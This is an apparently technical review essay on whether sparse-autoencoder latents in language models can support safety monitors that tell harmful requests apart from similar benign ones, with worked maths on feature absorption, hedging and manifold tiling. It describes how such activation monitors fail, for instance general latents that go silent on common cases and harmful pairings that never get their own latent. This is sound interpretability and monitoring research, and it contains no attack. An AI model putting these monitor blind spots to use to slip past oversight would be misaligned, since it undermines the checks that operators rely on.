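# Can Sparse Dictionary Features Resolve the Fine Distinctions That Safety Policies Draw?

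## What policies ask for and what a sparse dictionary offers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on how people may use their language models and monitor traffic for requests that break them. The usual monitor is a classifier that reads the text. Another kind reads the model's internal state while the model processes the text. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), or sparse dictionary, a network that splits the internal state into a very large number of units. Researchers can describe many of these units in a few words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". If some units matched the categories of a safety policy, a monitor could watch them and show a reviewer which one had set off an alarm. Matching them is difficult because policies often separate requests that closely resemble each other.

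Suppose one person asks a chatbot how to make realistic banknotes because he wants to spend them, and another asks because she is making props for a play. Or suppose a novelist wants a scene in which a cook poisons a dinner guest, and another user wants help poisoning an actual guest. The requests in each pair share a topic and most of their words. A unit that fires on "printing money" or "poison" will fire on both requests, so a monitor can't use it to tell which one to stop.

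### Where the published rules draw the line

The broadest rules mostly concern how a service is used. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services" and for developing weapons, though OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions case by case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, is more specific about money. It prohibits users from creating, buying or selling falsified documents, including currency. The policy has no rule on stage money, so a reviewer would have to judge from the notes' purpose and from details such as whether they could pass as real in a shop.

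Only some of Anthropic's rules make exceptions for fiction. The ban on impersonating real people does not cover "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but the ban on sexualizing minors applies to fiction and role-play too. Other exemptions depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic permits security testing if the system's owner has authorized it, and users with legitimate dual-use work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A monitor cannot detect the owner's permission from a model's internal state if nothing in the conversation indicates it.

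OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closest to giving matched examples. In one, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, and the model should calculate it. In another, the user asks for help building the bomb and says he needs the same volume to buy enough explosives. The model should refuse, although the arithmetic is identical. Similarly, the model may give a shopkeeper a list of common shoplifting methods to look out for, but it should not give a would-be thief tips on getting away with it. OpenAI concedes that people could use the shopkeeper's list to steal, and treats this as a matter for its usage policies.

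Some distinctions depend on the level of detail rather than the user's purpose. A general overview of methamphetamine and its chemical components is acceptable, but a recipe with quantities, temperatures and durations is not, whatever reason the user gives. Other distinctions depend on a neighboring sentence. "Where can I buy a rope?" is a shopping question on its own, but when it follows "I lost my job and I can't pay rent", OpenAI wants the model to respond to a possible suicide risk. These examples come from the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI has revised it twice since then, and its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the rules on illicit behavior, though both revisions also included small unlisted edits.

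Developers of moderation classifiers turn rules like these into labels. Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, built a family of small safety classifiers around a taxonomy of 996 labels: 16 broad, 126 mid-level and 854 narrow. Of the narrow labels, 24 are for safe text, including text on sensitive subjects such as defensive cybersecurity, and another 12 are for uncertain or miscellaneous cases. The largest dictionaries have millions of units, so the difficulty is not the number of labels but whether the units divide text along the same lines.

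The distinctions that policies draw also change over time. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) presents a moderation model from Ant Group that receives the current policy as part of its input. To make training data, the team edited the rules and labeled the same content again. Adding an exemption or narrowing a rule could change a label from unsafe to safe, and widening a rule could change it from safe to unsafe. On tests with changing rules, the version that reasons before answering was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. A label therefore depends on both the text and the policy. An SAE's units stay fixed once training ends, so none of them can mean "breaks the rules" under every policy. It is more realistic to hope for units that track the factors in a decision, such as explosives, a request for quantities, a stated plan, or a fictional frame.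 A monitor would then combine these units as the current rule requires.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, using that token and the ones before it. In the bomb example, the activations at the word "volume" can therefore carry information about an earlier "help me build". A list of $D$ numbers describes a point, or equivalently an arrow, in a space of $D$ dimensions.

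SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models use this space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that activations extend further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, by using directions that are almost at right angles. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for far more of these than the $D$ directions that can be exactly at right angles. This would explain why single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things, and why researchers look for directions instead.

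An SAE is a way to find such directions without telling the network what to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of that time from Anthropic. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each of $F$ units, which are the latents:

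$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i\right)$$

Each latent has its own encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and its own constant $c_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

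Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the encoder weights, the directions and the constants to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because the network could otherwise lower its loss by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ strongest latents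 on each token.

The training loss has no term for a safety policy or for human judgments about which differences matter. Stage money and counterfeit money get separate latents only if that helps reconstruct the activations sparsely.

A dictionary's width is its total number of latents, $F$, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent is alive if it fires at least once on a large sample of text, and dead otherwise. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In all three, L0 was below 300, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Over 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents were dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest, so the widest had about 12 million alive latents. It was eight times as wide as the middle one but had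 only four to five times as many alive latents, so width alone can overstate how fine a dictionary is.

### How a latent gets its name

Training produces numbered latents without descriptions. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the passages by how strongly the latent fires on them, and reads the top ones. For latent 31,164,353, Templeton and colleagues found passage after passage about the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can read passages for millions of latents by hand, so a language model usually does it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method. Researchers show a language model some texts on which the latent fires strongly and some on which it fires weakly, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the description, a language model marks which texts in a further sample contain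 the concept, and the researchers compare those marks with how strongly the latent fires on each text.

A name based on a latent's strongest examples is mainly evidence about specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues measured this by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of several latents. The text matched the description very well where a latent fired strongly, and less well as the activation weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks.

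Sensitivity is the reverse property, meaning the share of texts matching the description on which the latent fires. A list of top examples cannot reveal it, because the latent fired on every text in the list. If a latent's twenty strongest passages all describe poisonings in detective novels, a safety team searching the dictionary by keyword could find it under "poisoning", yet it might never fire when a user asks about poisoning someone real. A monitor that relied on it would then let those harmful requests through. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept and a latent may represent something narrower than its description. In one basic check, the bridge latent did fire on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They also warned against reading too much into latents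 for dangerous subjects, because a model that represents lying need not be lying.

### Probes, thresholds and false alarms

To test whether activations contain a distinction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. They label texts (as counterfeiting or stage money, for instance) and fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. A dense probe can use all $D$ numbers, while a k-sparse probe can use only $k$ chosen latents. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on the strength of a single latent.

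Each token in a text has its own activations, so a monitor needs a rule for reducing them to one score per text. One option is to read only the last token. Another is to take the maximum over tokens, $\max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$, so one strong firing anywhere is enough to flag the text. The maximum suits harmful requests, since the revealing phrase may be only a few words in a long message. But every additional token adds a chance of a false alarm. If a latent fired by mistake on each token with an independent probability of 1 in 100,000, a 2,000-token conversation would have about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm.

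Papers often summarize a classifier's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a monitor has to operate at one, and harmful requests are rare.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let a service receive a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Let the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the AUROC is 0.95, a figure that would look strong in a paper. The results then depend on how many harmless requests the operator is willing to flag:

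| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | about 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 22 | about 1,000 | 1 in 46 |
| 0.01% | 8 | about 100 | 1 in 13 |

At the loosest setting, reviewers would read about 10,000 innocent conversations a day to find 50 harmful ones. At the strictest setting, they would have a manageable number to read, but the monitor would miss 92 of the 100 harmful requests. For this reason, the share of harmful cases caught at a low false-positive rate is usually a better measure of a monitor than its AUROC.

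A monitor can have a low overall false-positive rate and still wrongly flag some groups of users often, because its mistakes are concentrated on hard negatives, the harmless texts that look harmful. Suppose 0.2% of harmless requests came from people such as prop makers and crime writers. A monitor that had learned to detect the topic, but not the distinction the policy draws, could flag half of those requests and no other harmless ones, and its false-positive rate would still be 0.1%.

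### Three senses of "resolve"

Whether a dictionary "resolves" a distinction can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

In the weakest sense, resolving a distinction means only that the activations contain it. A dense probe can test this. If it separates counterfeiters from prop makers on texts it has not seen, the information is there in a form that a simple classifier can use. But if the harmful examples mention shops and the harmless ones mention theaters, the probe can succeed on vocabulary alone. More convincing tests therefore use minimal pairs, which differ only in the part that decides the label.

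A stronger sense is that the SAE preserves the distinction. To test this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, or on all the latents together, and measure how much performance drops. Some loss is expected because, as Peng and colleagues point out, a reconstruction holds less information than the original activations. They cite this as a likely reason why Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found, across 113 tasks, that classifiers trained on latents did not beat those trained on raw activations. If a dictionary accounts for 65% of the variance, a difference that is slight in the activations but decisive for a policy could fall in the missing 35%.

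In the strongest sense, a dictionary resolves a distinction when one latent, or a few, carry it. A monitor whose alarms people can read requires this, and k-sparse probes test for it. A dictionary can fail this test and still preserve the distinction. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it through one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Prop money might likewise be represented by one latent for banknotes and another for theater. In wider dictionaries, a general latent may also be replaced by several specific ones (feature splitting), or fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers (feature absorption). Either way, the evidence for one policy category is spread over several latents.

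Success in the strongest sense implies that the information is in the activations, since the encoder computes every latent from them. But when a single latent fails to tell the forger from the prop maker, we can't conclude that the information is missing. The model may not represent the difference, the SAE may have lost it, or it may be spread over many latents. The SAE is still usable as a detector only in the last case, and its alarms are then harder to review. If an alarm traces back to four hundred latents that each contribute a little, a reviewer has hardly more to check than with a dense probe.

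## Theory of which distinctions a limited dictionary learns

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so many concepts do not get their own. Theory helps predict which concepts will lack a latent, and how latents divide up concepts that often occur together, such as a chemical and a reason for asking about it. Most of this theory works out which dictionary would have the lowest training loss, but training does not always find that dictionary.

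### Common concepts get latents first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a budgeting problem. They assume that activations are sums of concepts, that the directions of different concepts are at right angles, and that each latent serves only one concept. Concept $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and the SAE devotes $n_i$ of its $N$ latents to it. The average loss is then

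$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on a token that contains concept $i$.

In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present with strength 1. When a concept is present but has no latent, the reconstruction omits it and the loss is 1. With a latent, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. If concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, a latent for it therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common concepts. Templeton and colleagues had already seen roughly this ordering by frequency in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

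How far down the frequency ranking of concepts a dictionary reaches depends on how quickly frequencies fall. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the concept's rank. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a dictionary needs 100 times as many latents to reach concepts that are 1,000 times rarer. If one in 10,000 mentions of a chemical belongs to a harmful request, a latent for that harmful version would require a dictionary about 460 times as wide as the one in which the chemical first gets a latent. What matters is the frequency in the SAE's training text, not in a service's traffic, so a developer could make such a latent more likely by adding more harmful requests of this kind to that text.

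The formula also assumes that every concept adds an arrow of length 1 to the activations, but a fine distinction may add a shorter one. An arrow of length $s$ adds $s^2$ to the SAE's loss if no latent represents it and about $\lambda s$ if one does. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent reduces the loss by 0.9 per occurrence for an arrow of length 1, but by only 0.06 for an arrow of length 0.3. The concept with the shorter arrow would have to occur 15 times as often for its latent to reduce the total loss by the same amount.

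A concept without its own latent can still affect the latents that exist. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when concepts are correlated and outnumber an SAE's latents, the latents mix in parts of the correlated concepts. They think both conditions almost certainly hold in language models, and the mixing gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. For example, if most of the training text about lock-picking also concerned burglary, the lock-picking latent could point partly toward burglary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE also learns incorrect latents unless its L0, the number of active latents, is set correctly, and that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

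### Concepts that use up many latents

Some concepts need more than one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, activations for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colors lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds.

A circle shows why a manifold can take up many latents. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1, but a point halfway between two of them needs both, at a total strength of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, the highest total needed falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01. Each added latent lowers the sparsity penalty a little, even though four are enough for perfect reconstruction. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the latents spread out in this way, each covering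 a short arc, a pattern they call tiling.

If additional latents on a common manifold each keep reducing the loss slightly, adding them may reduce it more than representing a new but rare concept. Suppose the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a shrinking share of the latents goes to new concepts.

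Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off concepts, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts, because the manifold took about 97% of the latents. A short calculation gives the same split. If the manifold already has $n$ latents, one more reduces the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while a latent for the on-or-off concept at rank $i$ reduces it by $i^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ near 97 million, the two reductions are equal when $i$ is about 3 million.

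Real dictionaries probably don't behave like this. The simulation requires a manifold on which extra latents keep lowering the loss into the tens of millions. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, extra latents did lower the loss slowly, with $\beta$ around 0.05, at least up to 10,000 latents. But every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the center, whereas real concepts vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice.

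They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many would point in nearly the same direction as another latent. Few did, and in the one dictionary where they examined such pairs more closely, one latent of each pair was dead.

The value of $\alpha$ is harder to estimate. Michaud and colleagues put it at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how firing rates fall from the most to the least active latents in Gemma Scope. However, they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measurements imply a negative $\alpha$, which the model does not cover. Latents also need not match concepts one to one. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real SAEs are in.

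Even without a shortage of latents, tiling affects what a single latent means. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two clean ways to represent a manifold: a small fixed group of latents can span all of it, or each latent can cover one stretch. They found that SAEs mix the two, with many redundant latents firing at once. The dictionary may then preserve the whole manifold even though no single latent makes sense alone. This could matter for rules about the level of detail, such as OpenAI's line between an overview of methamphetamine and a recipe. If a model represents detail along a curve, latents would cover stretches of the curve, and a policy's cutoff could fall in the middle of a stretch covered by a single latent.

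### Why a general latent goes silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that an SAE can misrepresent concepts even when it has a latent for each. They built artificial activations from four concepts, each with a direction orthogonal to the others in a 50-dimensional space. One general concept occurred in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

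The next experiment differed only in when one of the rarer concepts occurred. That concept still appeared in 5% of samples, but now only when the general concept did, as "sarin" occurs only where "nerve agent" applies. This change produced feature absorption. The latent for the specific concept now pointed in the combined direction of both concepts, while the latent for the general concept kept its correct direction but stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present.

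The sparsity penalty explains it. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the general direction and $\mathbf{s}$ the specific one, both of length 1, so a sample with both concepts is $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$. Two separate latents can rebuild it with strength 1 each. A single latent pointing along $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ can also rebuild it, and by Pythagoras it needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. An L1 penalty charges for total strength, while an L0 penalty charges for the number of active latents:

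| Latents active on a sample with both concepts | L1 cost | L0 cost | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and specific, kept separate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged latent only | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged latent plus general latent | 2.41 | 2 | 1 |

Either penalty is smaller with the merged latent, and the reconstruction is equally good. The general latent has to stay off when the merged latent fires, because otherwise the reconstruction would contain $\mathbf{g}$ twice, as the last row shows. A negative encoder weight on the specific concept keeps it off. With encoder weights $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$, the general latent's strength is 1 on a sample with only the general concept and $1 - 1 = 0$ on a sample with both.

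Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. In their proof, the merged latent's direction is allowed to grow longer at no charge, so its L1 cost drops all the way to 1. Charging for length, as Templeton and colleagues' loss does, gives a smaller saving but the same conclusion. If the specific latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the cost is

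$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption.

In TopK dictionaries, absorption instead frees one of the $K$ active latents for something else. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a TopK variant trained on twelve concepts and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a more general construction, in which a general latent first stops activating on the case that activates it most weakly, and that case gets its own latent.

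The proof requires a strict hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If the specific concept sometimes occurs alone, a fully merged latent cannot reconstruct it in those cases, because latents can only add directions, not subtract them. Partial absorption can still be worthwhile, since absorbing a small share $\delta$ saves an amount proportional to $\delta$ but causes an error proportional only to $\delta^2$. Chanin and colleagues tested a specific concept that occurred with the general one 95% of the time. The general latent's strength fell from 1 when the general concept occurred alone to 0.67 when both were present. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 on that latent would have missed every sample with both concepts.

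A safety monitor that relies on a general nerve-agent latent may miss the well-known agents. Nerve agents that appear often in the training text are the most likely to have their own latents, and the general latent would then not activate on them. A monitor that also checked the specific latents could still detect these agents, but its designers would have to find all of those latents.

### A thousand topics and two purposes

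A topic and a purpose need not form a hierarchy. People ask about a chemical for legitimate and harmful reasons, and they have both kinds of reasons for asking about other chemicals. An invented example shows what can happen instead. Let there be 1,000 chemical topics and two purposes, legitimate and harmful, each with its own direction of length 1. Every request has one topic and one purpose. A dictionary can represent the requests in two ways:

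- With 1,002 separate latents, one for each topic and each purpose, every request activates two latents at an L1 cost of 2.
- With 2,000 combined latents, one for each pairing, every request activates one latent at an L1 cost of 1.41.

With separate latents, a monitor can watch the single latent for harmful purpose. If the latents are combined, harmful purpose is spread over 1,000 of them, and the best single latent catches only 0.1% of harmful requests when the topics are equally common. A dense probe trained on all the latents could do well in both cases.

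Sparsity favors the combined latents whenever the dictionary has room for them. If room is short, their value depends on how often each pairing occurs. Suppose each topic appears once per million tokens of training text and one mention in 1,000 is harmful. Taking $\lambda = 0.1$ and the savings worked out above, a billion tokens give these totals:

| Latent | Occurrences per billion tokens | Loss saved per billion tokens |
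|---|---|---|
| One topic | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmful purpose, shared by all topics | 1,000 | 900 |
| One topic with legitimate purpose | 999 | 59 |
| One topic with harmful purpose | 1 | 0.06 |

The combined latents reduce the loss by less because they only lower the sparsity penalty on requests that the separate latents already reconstruct. A combined latent for a legitimate pairing is still worth adding if every concept without a latent is at least 15 times rarer than the pairing. A latent for the harmful pairing is a thousand times less valuable, so the dictionary will almost never learn one. This rarity helps the monitor because the shared latent for harmful purpose collects occurrences from all 1,000 topics.

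This depends on the model using the same direction for harmful purpose in every topic. If the model represents a harmful question about one chemical very differently from a harmful question about another, there is no shared direction for a latent to learn, and each difference appears only as often as its own pairing of topic and harmful purpose. The shared direction must also be strong enough. If its length were 0.3, its latent would save 60 per billion tokens instead of 900, and it would have to compete with the combined latents for a place in the dictionary.

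The argument that combinations can crowd out rare concepts goes back to Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. Till considered a dictionary with three latents, trained on data with three concepts, two of them common and often found together. Training might use the third latent for the common pair and leave the rare concept with none. A wider dictionary does not necessarily fix this, because two concepts can occur together in many proportions and the new latents may represent those different mixtures. Till suggested that this explains why wider dictionaries contain latents as specific as one for the word "the" in texts on topology.

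In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on data with no hierarchy. Each sample contained one concept from each of two pairs, and all four combinations were equally common. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. When 75% of samples contained only one concept, the SAEs found the separate concepts more often, but not reliably. SAEs can therefore learn combined latents even when neither concept implies the other.

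Anders and colleagues expect dictionaries in larger systems to learn a separate latent for each concept rather than for each pairing. With $n$ concepts in each set, there are $n^2$ pairings and only $2n$ concepts, so as $n$ grows, each pairing becomes much rarer than the concepts in it. This argument is weaker for a thousand topics and two purposes, because there are only about twice as many pairings as concepts. If the purposes are equally common, each pairing is half as common as its topic. Their model was also tiny, with two-dimensional activations, so it provides little evidence about how often dictionaries learn latents for pairings in a language model.

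### Keeping the family and losing its members

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome. It considers a family of concepts, such as fruit, with members such as apple, banana and pear. Each member's direction is $\mathbf{g} + a\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is shared by the family, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is unique to that member, and $a$ is the size of the unique part. Several members can be active at once.

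If $k$ members are active, a dictionary with a latent for each member rebuilds the activations perfectly and pays an L0 penalty of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the family latent pays $\lambda$ once but loses all the unique parts, for an error of $a^2 k$. The family latent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{a^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, for example, the boundary is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.31 for five. A strong sparsity penalty and small differences between members favor a dictionary that represents only the family.

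In this outcome, which the paper calls parent absorption, the dictionary keeps the general latent and drops the specific ones. In the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the specific latents survive and the general one fails to activate on some of its cases. The member latents in *HiPACE* even have the same form as Chanin and colleagues' merged latents, since each includes the family direction. The paper's introduction presents the boundary as an explanation of the earlier finding, but its appendix acknowledges that the theorem does not predict general latents that fail to activate on some of their cases.

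The two outcomes would cause different mistakes. Suppose the family is "explosives" and its members are mining, demolition and bomb-making. If the dictionary keeps only the family latent, a monitor flags quarry engineers along with bomb-makers, and no combination of latents can tell them apart. If the members absorb the family direction, the explosives latent can fail to fire on bomb-making, but a separate bomb-making latent would still fire.

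The boundary applies only when at least two members are active on the same token. With one active member, using the member latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and using the family latent adds $a^2 + \lambda$, so the member latent is always better if the dictionary has room for it. Many requests concern a single substance or plan. For these, the dictionary is more likely to miss members because it is too narrow, since a rare member without its own latent would activate only the family latent. A family could therefore have a general latent that fires on rare members but not on common ones, which have their own latents.

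The evidence for the boundary in trained dictionaries is limited. The predicted boundary matched all 30 artificial settings to within 15%, but that test compared the same two costs as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The next test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and word families from the lexical database WordNet. It was preregistered and gave a correlation of +0.41, where the theory required −0.6 or lower. This result was attributed to a bias from family size, and a different measure was developed, which gave −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on held-out families. That is better evidence than a test on only the data used to choose the measure, but it comes from a single small model, and the estimated boundary uses the size of the family in place of the number of active members.

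### Detecting a concept and separating it

Costs tell us which latents training should favor. A different question is whether any latents could draw a given line. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. They define three levels of success, which can apply to one latent or to several that must all fire together:

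- **Detection:** the latents fire on every example of the concept, whatever else they fire on.
- **Separation:** they fire together on every example of the concept and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation:** the region where they fire also fits the concept closely in the rest of activation space, including places where the data has no examples.

A latent for "poison" detects requests to poison someone if it fires on all of them, but it doesn't separate them from crime fiction. Approximation matters when users write requests unlike any in the test data.

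A latent with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can put all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. Several latents that must fire together can enclose a region from many sides, but the region cannot have dents or holes, because if two activations lie inside it, so does every point on the straight line between them.

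For a policy, this means that no harmless request can have activations that lie between those of harmful ones. If a prop maker's request had activations halfway between those of two counterfeiters' requests, any group of latents that all fired on both counterfeiters' requests would also fire on the prop maker's. A wider dictionary would not change this. A monitor could still succeed by detecting the two kinds of counterfeiting separately and flagging either, or by combining the latents' strengths in a more flexible way.

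Combining latents can make a concept much easier to detect. In artificial data with a concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent detected that concept with an F1 score of 0.41, and seven latents together scored 0.89. F1 reaches 1 when a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. A concept at the edge of the data needed only one latent for a perfect score. Combining latents does not always help much. On embeddings of Yelp reviews, three latents raised the F1 score for one-star sentences only from 0.54 to 0.59.

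The number of latents is not a serious limit, because latents can fire in combination. A dictionary of 1,000 latents has 500,500 combinations of one or two latents. In the chemistry example, 1,002 latents can pick out all 2,000 pairings, since each pairing is a topic latent and a purpose latent firing together. Putting the latents' boundaries in the right places is harder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that suitable latents can exist if the encoder's weights are chosen freely, but not that training will find them.

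They also examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using groups of words nested by their first letters, such as words beginning with "st" within those beginning with "s". Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs remained properly nested in the best-matching latents. Almost all the latents that absorbed part of a letter also fired on many words that did not begin with that letter, as when an "st" latent fired on "estanding". So absorption in a real dictionary can occur between latents that overlap without forming the strict hierarchy in Chanin and colleagues' proof.

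### What training finds in practice

The lowest-loss dictionary predicts what an SAE will learn only if training comes close to it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on artificial data with 256 concepts packed into 64 dimensions. Some concepts formed strict pairs, in which one occurred only with the other. In theory, the lowest-loss dictionary for just two such concepts merges them. Plascencia trained SAEs from 20 random starts in each of ten settings, varying the sparsity penalty, the share of paired concepts and the width.

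None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the concepts, and none contained a merged latent as Plascencia defined it. A latent matched a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of concepts had a match. The reconstructions were still nearly perfect. Another 3,300 runs used a faster, more common training method and covered all 165 planned settings. None of them recovered all the concepts or produced a merged latent, and at most 4.6% of concepts had a match. A third of these runs could not have recovered every concept because their SAEs had only 128 latents.

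In the ten main settings, these SAEs activated about 75 to 123 latents per sample, although the samples contained only four to eight concepts on average. An SAE with more active latents than the space has dimensions can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. The large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet activate fewer than 300 latents out of millions, so they may behave differently. Plascencia also used only the basic ReLU design with an L1 penalty, without TopK or the usual methods for reviving dead latents.

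The results still contrast sharply with the four-concept experiment, in which the SAE found every independent concept and merged the dependent pair. Changing the share of paired concepts made almost no difference in the crowded space. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents had a larger effect, raising the share of matched concepts from 0.1% to 3.6% in the only direct comparison among the main settings.

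## Which concepts get their own latent in trained dictionaries

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so researchers can't count how many an SAE has missed, as they can with artificial data, where every concept is known. The closest substitute is to take a family of concepts the model clearly knows, such as the London boroughs, and look for a latent for each member. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

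### The coverage study on Claude 3 Sonnet

"Scaling Monosemanticity" searched for each concept by giving the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely have counted, but one for "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have.

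Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the widest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

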